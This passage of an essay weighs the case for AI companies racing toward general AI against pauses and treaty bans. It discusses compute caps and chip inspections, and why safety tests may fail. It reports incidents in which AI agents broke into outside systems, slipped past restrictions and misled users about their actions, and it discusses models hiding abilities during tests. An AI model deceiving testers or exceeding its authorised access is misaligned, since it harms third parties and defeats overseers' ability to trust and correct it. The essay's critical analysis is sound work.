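If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 48%. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, don't give probabilities, but they consider the project unacceptably dangerous and prefer an internationally coordinated halt. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion on grounds of self-interest. They argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely and leaves less room for safety research to work, that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, and that cooperation could bring most of the benefits at a much smaller risk.

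### Does "someone else would do it" excuse a wrong?

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons AI companies do what he considers impermissible. As an example, he quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He thinks this logic does influence people in the companies, but adds that explaining their behavior doesn't automatically excuse it.

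Even if someone else would build general AI anyway, that alone doesn't justify building it first. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have found somebody else, even if that's true and the victim would have died the same day. If being replaceable were an excuse, nobody in a large enough group of willing killers would be doing anything wrong.

The race argument is stronger than the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because the careful developer claims to make a difference to the outcome. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a bus full of passengers down a mountain road, and the only other person who can drive has no licence. Most people would say she should take his place, even though she would be putting the passengers at risk without their permission. But that judgement depends on her getting him out of the driver's seat. A developer who enters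 the race without any means of stopping the rival may add to the danger, like someone who fights the drunk man for the wheel while the bus is moving.

The woman can also assume that the passengers would agree, since there is no time to ask them. AI companies have had years to ask the public, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted them to wait until they could demonstrate control. The question was about companies in general, so the answers don't show what voters would want one careful company to do if the rest refused to wait. But they do make it hard for that company to presume public support.

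A person deciding whether to work for such a company faces a different choice, because one employee can do little to start or stop the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its AI, Claude. He doubted that any private company, including Anthropic, should be taking such risks with everyone's lives, but he thought he could do more good by helping to shape the system than by staying away. These views are compatible, because someone can improve the safety of a project that shouldn't exist, just as an engineer can make an illegal mine less likely to collapse. But even if Carlsmith's reasons justify taking the job, they don't justify the company's decision to build. Hiring him could even make that decision worse, if having respected safety researchers on the staff makes the company look more trustworthy than it is.

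### Stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander named the opposite strategy "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Supporters of SURA hold that a company that takes the alignment problem seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also say that employees who share the worry should quit, and that a country that shares it should restrict AI on its own.

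Alexander opposes this strategy but not a pause. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best and that people should work for one, but that it probably won't happen. Humanity's best remaining chance would then be the companies that care about alignment, and humanity would lose that chance if those companies had already stopped.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds an economic reason. Safety measures such as monitoring a system during training, or delaying when something looks dangerous, take money and time, so he argues that a company needs a lead over its competitors to use them. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) This is a good argument against a pause that only uses up the lead,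 but not against a company using its lead to go more slowly, which is what he says the lead is for.

Under Alexander's fallback plan, the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer and release it just before the others catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares this plan with the cruder view that America must simply win. He finds its tone much wiser than the nationalists' but thinks both amount to basically the same thing, "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". This doesn't refute Alexander, because one of the groups that call themselves the good guys might be right. But outsiders can't easily tell which, and if every group acts on the same reasoning, the result is the race between A and B.

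Mowshowitz says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. The race argument provides such a reason only if stopping would leave people in more danger, which depends on what kind of stopping is possible.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander chose the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and moves the staff to alignment research and products. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with other companies. If the others don't follow, it starts training again.

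The game with A and B shows why a pause could be worth trying. Suppose both are already racing, at a total risk of 20%, and a failed pause would cut A's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%. The risk would then rise to 21%. If B joined the pause and the two used the time to halve the danger, the risk would fall to 10%. On these figures, A should pause if there is more than a one in eleven chance that B will join. A longer pause would add more risk if it failed, and A might find it hard to tell whether B had really stopped.

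Irving also disagrees that it must be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would react, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A company that simply pauses and watches what happens has less to work out in advance.

### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for which safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes the race argument company policy, since it assumes that a pause is pointless for anyone who isn't well ahead. It also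 gives competitors more reason to keep going in a close race, because they can expect that Anthropic probably will too.

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now, he thought, an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He made clear that pacing didn't mean halting, and he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits on how fast companies in democratic countries develop AI, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

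Other developers responded within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed about pacing frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis supported the call as well, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

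Altman's pledge is evidence against the strongest claim of futility, that nothing one company does can change what its rivals do. Anthropic took a step alone, and its main competitor promised to match it. The step was cheap compared with a pause, however, and a promise isn't the same as keeping it. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. The refusals in Washington and Beijing support a weaker claim, that a company that slows down can't count on governments to make everyone else do so. (Whether governments could enforce a ban is a separate question.)

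Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay makes sense only if he thinks at least some of that lead is more valuable as time for safety work than as a way to stay ahead of someone more reckless.

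Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same report. This suggests that Google kept releasing new models despite Hassabis's support for pacing in September. The releases don't show how Google would respond to Anthropic's delay, because all four came out before Amodei announced it.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a system that Anthropic can no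 longer stop, six waits of 14 days delay the disaster by 84 days. By the same calculation, the longer waits would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is about the extra time that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström thinks that people on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay its destruction. Amodei can use the race argument to reply that Anthropic wouldn't delay anything by waiting if a competitor reached the same point on the original date. But this reply is weaker for a company in the lead. Amodei admits that the leader speeds up the field, so a leader that waits probably slows it down at least a little, even if nobody agrees to wait with it.

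Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Someone who builds only because others would build anyway should say yes, since such a pause would remove their only reason for building. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger from authoritarian states, but also the great benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise doesn't fit the race argument either, because a developer who relied on the race argument would have to keep building an unsafe system as long as a rival's was likely to be worse. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on his belief that Anthropic can make general AI safe, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would find out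 if it were false.

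## Would a prohibition leave people safer than careful development?

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and these two objections need different answers. A ban is infeasible if governments won't agree to it or can't enforce it, and undesirable if it would leave people worse off even when agreed to and enforced. Both objections depend on what the ban would involve. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

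### How a ban would work

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues would limit the computing that goes into it, counted in arithmetical operations:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must show officials its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
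- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty would let people keep running these models but not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Inspectors can't enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in under three hours. Inspectors would therefore monitor declared sites continuously, using cameras and power readings to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. New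 chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them.

Limiting computing power isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general systems, into training them on scattered small clusters, and into faster AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. That may be feasible, since the top AI companies employ only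 about 5,000 technical staff. Research on narrow tools, such as programs for medical diagnosis, could continue.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council where each had a veto. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

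The treaty's rule for surprise inspections looks like a serious weakness. Any country may request an inspection of a suspected site, but the council has to approve it unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the treaty encourages countries to use.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a simpler ban two years earlier. It has the same ceiling of 10^24 operations, with regulation starting at 10^21, but it also forbids general AI by name, for both military and civilian use. The ban on general AI would cover a system trained below the ceiling, if officials recognised it as general AI. Countries would report their own chips and negotiate most of the inspection rules later. An international agency could lift the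 ceiling once it had compelling evidence that the agency itself could build such systems safely.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) is more concerned with what kind of system people build. He argues on the essay's website that nobody should combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system until people can guarantee that it is secure. What he calls "Tool AI" would stay legal. He counts an auction bot, for example, among the least problematic systems, because it acts on its own but can do only one thing. Aguirre would also cap the computing used to train and run models, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, even if the developers had been careful.

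His approach would preserve more of AI's benefits than a ban on all large models. But it is hard to keep a general, highly capable model from becoming autonomous, because a user can write a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and lets it act on them. Strict liability can deter ordinary accidents, but it could not be enforced after human extinction.

### When an imperfect ban is still safer

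Some developers would probably break any ban, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Suppose careful development carries a 10% risk of extinction. A ban would give researchers time to reduce this to 3%, but if somebody builds general AI in secret first, the risk is 30%. If *l* is the chance of such a leak, the ban is safer as long as

0.30 × l + 0.03 × (1 − l) < 0.10

which means that *l* must be below about 26%. If careful developers could get the risk down to 5% without a ban, *l* would have to be below about 7%. And if researchers learned nothing during the ban, it would be no safer than careful development even if everyone obeyed it.

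These numbers are invented, but they help in judging objections to a ban. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some come from the campaign. For example, people who warn of a disaster that doesn't come may lose credibility, or some campaigners may turn violent. Others come from the ban itself and could make a ban more dangerous than careful development.

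### Secret and military projects

A ban might only move the work to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Bostrom warns that if the ban exempted national security, armed forces could take over the work from companies, and they would have more interest in destructive uses and less public oversight. In the calculation above, that would raise both the chance of a leak and the risk if one happens.

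Scher and colleagues agree that a partial ban would fail in this way. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty therefore aims to cover every country and has no military exemption.

Intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues aren't sure they could find one with 1,000. A thousand H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days, though they would take more than three years to reach a hundred times that limit. So a secret project of that size could easily break the rules but would struggle to train a much larger model, unless its researchers found better methods or started from a stolen model.

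Military computers are the harder problem. To make the treaty acceptable to governments, Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. A government that wanted to cheat would be most likely to do it at those sites.

### Sudden progress when the ban ends

If hardware and methods kept improving during a ban, developers could make years of progress almost at once when it ended. Bostrom calls the unused potential an overhang. People would go straight from weak systems to very powerful ones, without time to learn from the systems in between. In the worst case, the ban would last until somebody could run a superintelligence on an ordinary computer, and governments could no longer control it.

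A strong objection to a ban that limits only training is that methods could keep improving. If they kept improving threefold every year, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Progress would probably be slower, since researchers couldn't test their ideas on large models, but the resulting jump in ability could still be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues would reduce the overhang by banning the research and letting the council limit chip production. Governments could also lift the ban in stages, perhaps raising the ceiling tenfold at a time and studying the new models before raising it again. That would be safer than ending the ban overnight, though it would work only if no country rushed ahead.

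Supporters of careful development can reply that researchers will learn most about safety once they have a finished system to study, as Bostrom assumes, and that the system can help with the work. If so, a ban that starts too early wastes years on slow research. It could also make people less willing to pause later, when a pause would achieve more.

Scher and colleagues answer that an early general AI might be too weak to work out how to align a superintelligence, while a stronger one would be more likely to be misaligned itself. They also want to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to police its use as well as the training of new ones. In 2025, they thought running existing models wouldn't obviously speed up AI research very much. Developers have released much more capable models since, and if those can do a good deal of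 AI research, inspectors would already have to check what people ask them to do.

It is a real disagreement about timing, and neither side can show that it is right.

 

### Inspections, secrecy and war

Enforcing a ban requires a powerful authority, which Bostrom fears could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company.

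The chip inspections wouldn't be very unusual. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site. The research ban would go much further, since it would forbid people from publishing or teaching certain ideas. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

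The research ban also protects people from more intrusive inspections. If methods improved threefold every year, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to less than one within three years to keep the same control, and would then be checking computers in people's homes. Without controls on research, governments could avoid the overhang only through much wider surveillance, so anyone who supports a long ban has to accept one intrusion or the other.

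Enforcement could also start a war. Members of the treaty would promise not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as an act of aggression. A small country might have to tolerate such a strike, but China or the United States probably wouldn't. If the threat of a strike is credible only against weak countries, the treaty can work only if the two strongest countries want to obey it.

Aguirre replies in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that a race could also lead to war. A government that saw a rival close to general AI would expect to lose its power and might attack first. He thinks that unless people stop the race, it can end only in a catastrophic conflict or with AI in control. That is too strong, because rivals might also slow down together without stopping. But he is right that the danger of war counts against both policies, so critics can't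 use it only against a ban.

### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

Bostrom also worries that governments might keep extending a ban they had presented as a brief pause. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people would put it off again. This could happen even if everyone acted rationally. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades.

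He thinks competition would probably prevent this if several developers could launch, but an international body with broad control over timing would face no competition. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would create such a body and has no end date. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the ban, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods work. But the council could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after everyone else thought it safe to end.

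Governments could instead let the ban lapse after, say, twenty years unless both countries renewed it. One impatient government could then end it too soon by refusing to renew. Ending the ban too late is easier to correct than ending it too soon, because people who are still alive can change their minds, but that would not help anyone who had died waiting for a cure.

A smaller agreement would avoid much of this. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would require neither a ban on research nor a worldwide authority. It would also give researchers much less time than a prohibition would, so it suits people who think the remaining safety problems are nearly solved.

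### What past bans show

At a summit in Washington in 2015, scientists from several countries discussed heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants can inherit. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute's statement sets almost the same conditions for superintelligence. Dozens of countries forbid heritable genome editing, though no worldwide treaty does.

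In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many in China, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No rush of imitators followed. Restraint held fairly well without international inspectors, probably because few people had much to gain from editing embryos. It gives an army no advantage, and most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead.

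It still failed once, and the world could survive that failure. If a ban on superintelligence failed, people might not be able to try again. General AI is also worth a great deal of money, and both companies and armies want it.

A government can sign a ban on a weapon it still wants and keep developing it, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. It signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

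The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. This is a reason not to rely on countries to report their own chips, as Miotti's draft treaty does until they agree on inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet bioweapons programme supports the offer of asylum in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, but he defected after the programme had been running for well over a decade, and a secret AI project might need far less time.

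Large AI data centres would be easier to monitor than biological weapons laboratories, because they use an enormous amount of electricity and depend on chips from a few factories, whereas a laboratory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Finished AI models would be harder to control, because somebody can copy one in hours and no inspector can be sure of having found every copy. A treaty banning superintelligence would also have to work better than the most successful arms agreements, because one exception could be enough to kill everyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

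### Where governments stand

No major government supports anything close to these treaties. In September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed even Amodei's milder plan to slow down. Later that month, Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The bill in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not become law.

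Axios reported in September that the two governments would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Scher and colleagues recommend setting up such a hotline immediately, long before a full treaty is signed. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't commit either country to stop developing AI.

The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argued in 2025 that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle, which holds that when a threat is serious enough, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act. If they are right, a government can't defend doing nothing by pointing out that experts disagree about the risk.

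The argument supports regulation better than it supports a ban. A government could claim to meet such a duty by licensing developers and testing their models. Lawyers also disagree about how far, if at all, the precautionary principle binds states. Enforcement would be difficult because neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

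### If a ban can't be enforced

Whether governments should ban general AI is a different question from whether a company may build it. Most people think it is wrong to betray a friend's secret, but hardly anyone thinks it should be illegal. Similarly, someone could accept all of Bostrom's warnings about bans and still think that each developer ought to stop. A ban could also be justified even if a particular developer was doing nothing wrong, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who could safely go faster.

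To defend building general AI, a company has to show that its own decision to build makes people safer. The failure of a treaty supports that defense only if it makes a more dangerous rival likely to go ahead.

Even a ban that a rival might evade could weaken that defence. In the earlier example, the company's system carries a 15% risk of extinction and its rival's carries 25%. If the rival is 80% likely to go ahead, abstaining carries a 20% risk, so building lowers the danger. If a ban cuts that likelihood to 40%, abstaining carries a 10% risk, and building makes people less safe.

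## Can a developer show that a general AI is safe enough?

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he believes people can build general AI safely. To justify acting on that belief, a developer needs a limit on the risk it will take, evidence that its system is within the limit, and the willingness to stop if the evidence isn't good enough.

AI companies have published rules that appear to limit how they develop and release models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers adopt these rules to keep the risks from their most advanced models "at an acceptable level". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches a "High" level of ability in a dangerous field, OpenAI won't release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If the model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Carnegie Endowment's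 *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of such rules: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay if they aren't ready.

An advantage of these rules is that people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives. But the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, also complained that companies lacked a rigorous justification for the numerical thresholds they did set. A company can therefore follow its own rules fully without knowing whether the extinction risk is 0.01% or 10%.

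### Who has to prove what?

Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers. A developer might object that people in a free society may do as they like until someone shows that they are doing harm, just as courts presume a defendant innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise.

But building general AI is more like flying a plane than standing trial. The presumption of innocence protects people from punishment for things they may not have done. A pilot's licence is meant to protect other people from accidents, so pilots have to show that they can fly, and passengers don't have to prove that the plane will crash. The developer also knows far more about its system than outsiders do, so if critics had to prove the danger, a company could strengthen its position by running fewer tests.

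OpenAI already accepts the burden of showing safety for one kind of AI. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes the company's September 2026 blog post on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI would develop its own successors without people. The post said "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". A general AI could do nearly all the intellectual work of an AI researcher, so the same condition should arguably apply to building one.

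A better objection is that proof takes time and people die while they wait for it. But a year's deaths are only about 0.8% of the deaths from a system that killed everyone. If another year of work would settle whether the system was safe, even someone who counted only the people now alive should wait unless they were already more than 99.2% sure that it was safe.

The developer therefore still bears the burden of proof, but the harm from delay limits how much proof critics can reasonably ask for. If another year of work would teach nobody anything, people would die during the wait for no benefit, and demanding more proof would amount to a permanent ban. So it matters a great deal at what point safety researchers would learn the most.

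### Build it quickly, then wait

Bostrom thinks they would learn the most just after developers finish the system. He divides the work into stages:

- *Phase 1* lasts until general AI exists. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know exactly how the real system will work. Safety improves at a moderate pace.
- *Phase 2a* is the first few weeks or months with the finished system. Researchers can look for its faults, change it and try out ways of supervising it. Safety improves very fast.
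- *Phase 2b* lasts about a year. The easiest problems are gone, but researchers still have the real system to work on and advanced AI to help them, so progress is still fast.
- *Phase 2c* lasts several years, with progress back at about the pace of Phase 1.
- *Phase 2d* goes on indefinitely. Only fundamental research is left, and progress is very slow.

Bostrom calls the burst of progress at the start of Phase 2 a "safety windfall", and it explains why a short pause is usually best in his model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finished system carries a 20% extinction risk. Three months of work halve the risk, and another year halves it again, to 5%. After that, research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. The first 15 months lower the risk by 15 percentage points, while about 1% of people die from other causes. The next year would lower it by only a quarter of a point,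 while another 0.8% die. Someone who wants to save as many people now alive as possible should therefore launch after 15 months, at a 5% risk, while someone who also counts future generations would keep waiting.

If developers can choose how fast to reach general AI as well as how long to pause, hurrying is often the best choice in the model, because it lets them start the most productive research earlier. In one case, they build and launch a system within 1.3 years, when building it would otherwise have taken five.

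The windfall is an assumption, since nobody has had a general AI to study. It is reasonable, because engineers usually learn more from a machine than from plans for it, but it may not hold for a machine cleverer than the engineers. The plan also requires developers to pause when they have the most to lose by pausing. Bostrom thinks competition makes the length of Phase 1 hard to change, while he thinks company leaders or governments might choose the length of the pause. But competition continues after one company finishes. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the rival will have its own system before a 15-month pause is half over. A long pause would probably need the same agreement between companies or governments that critics of a ban think unrealistic.

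### What a passed test shows

Developers may not know how dangerous their finished system is. Bostrom models this by supposing that the chance it would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. In his model, researchers test the system every time their work has cut that chance by another fifth. The system's probability of failing each test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe.

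Passing one test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems hardly ever pass. The chance that the risk is 95% or more falls from 29% to less than 2%. The 20% figure is a weighted average of the seven risks, with each risk *r* given a weight of 1 − *r*. The calculations in this part use Bostrom's set-up but are new, and they leave out the safety work between tests.

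The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, as Bostrom acknowledges. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. Five passes in a row therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one, and favouring it by 20 to one would take 26. Distinguishing a perfectly safe system from one at Aaronson's limit of 2% with the same confidence would take 149 passes in a row, and distinguishing it from one at Compton's limit of three in a million would take about a million.

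Bostrom says such tests can separate the "clearly terrible" from the "not obviously terrible". In his model, this lets developers replace a fixed launch date with a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Under this policy, they launch within a year or two in most cases, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer who had promised to stay below a 2% risk could not keep that promise by relying on a handful of such tests.

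The model also rests on an important optimistic assumption that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail.

### Why a dangerous system might pass

Häggström thinks the companies' current tests don't work. He accepts that no model has yet caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mostly because the models aren't capable enough to cause one.

One of his objections is that testing cannot cover every situation a system will meet after release. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 many months after OpenAI released it in 2023. Nobody can fly a new plane through every possible storm either, but engineers understand why a wing holds, so they can work out which untested storms it would survive. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models.

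A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, for example by hiding an ability. Testers can then trust the results only if the system isn't trying to deceive them, which is one of the things they need to find out. Häggström calls the procedure largely circular and "therefore, strictly speaking, useless". In Bostrom's model, if systems with a risk of 80% or more hide their intentions well enough to pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the average risk from 50% to just 49%.

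Tests are still useful, because a failure is good evidence of danger. A dishonest job applicant can prepare for an interview, but if the interviewer catches him lying, she has good reason not to hire him. Similarly, a failed test can give developers a good reason to stop, even when a pass wouldn't give them a good reason to go ahead.

Häggström warns that testing itself exposes staff to danger. This applies especially to a system that is very good at manipulating people, since the testers would be the first people it could manipulate. That is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, because during the most productive months of his pause, researchers would be working closely with a finished general AI that they didn't yet know to be safe.

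### What happened in 2026

The table lists several incidents in 2026 that bear on these objections. It draws on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, The Business Times and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers.

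| What happened | When it happened | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model that can work for very long periods got around restrictions and published results that it should have shared only with staff | During an internal evaluation | Paused access, added safeguards and restored limited access |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | During a security test | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer |
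| Anthropic's models hacked into outside systems in four cases | During tests | Disclosed three cases in July and a fourth in September |
| An OpenAI agent slipped through a gap in internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | Before release | Paused training of its most capable models |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about its actions and went beyond what they had authorised | In tests before release | Cancelled the release |

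None of this shows that any of these models could kill everyone, or would try to. In the cases described in OpenAI's report on the long-running model, the model pursued its task too persistently and ignored restrictions that got in the way, which is very different from trying to take over the world. It is still worrying because, if almost any goal gives a system a reason to remove obstacles, as the argument goes, more capable systems will behave the same way.

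The incidents support Häggström's objection that testing can expose people to danger. Some of the victims were organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. All of the incidents happened before or outside public release, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have prevented none of the break-ins. The incidents also show that outsiders can't rely on companies to report problems promptly. According to The Business Times, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and company officials knew about it for weeks before it became public.

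They also support his point about coverage. OpenAI says its existing tests missed the long-running model's failures, and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It recommends giving a model to a few users first, watching it closely, and learning from what goes wrong. This is sensible when the failure is an embarrassing post on a public website, but it is a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill everyone, because there might be no one left to learn from it. Bostrom could fairly reply that OpenAI discovered these problems only because it had the model to study, which is what he means by a windfall.

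GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for those who defend testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The tests therefore had some use, though they could detect only the deception that the model failed to hide. The result also fits poorly with Bostrom's model, in which a system only gets safer as work goes on, because the predecessor had come out less than a month earlier and was more trustworthy. If developers keep improving a system's abilities during the pause, they may lose some of the safety they have gained.

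Some developers have paused work for safety. OpenAI said in August that a significant number of its projects involving Astra models were on hold until they met stricter security requirements. This is evidence that companies will sometimes give up a release or delay training for safety. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again, and some of the pauses lasted only weeks. Altman described the cancelled release as a normal business decision, since users wouldn't have liked the model. A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that users loved and investors were waiting for because it had a small but real chance of killing everyone.

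### From tests to safety cases

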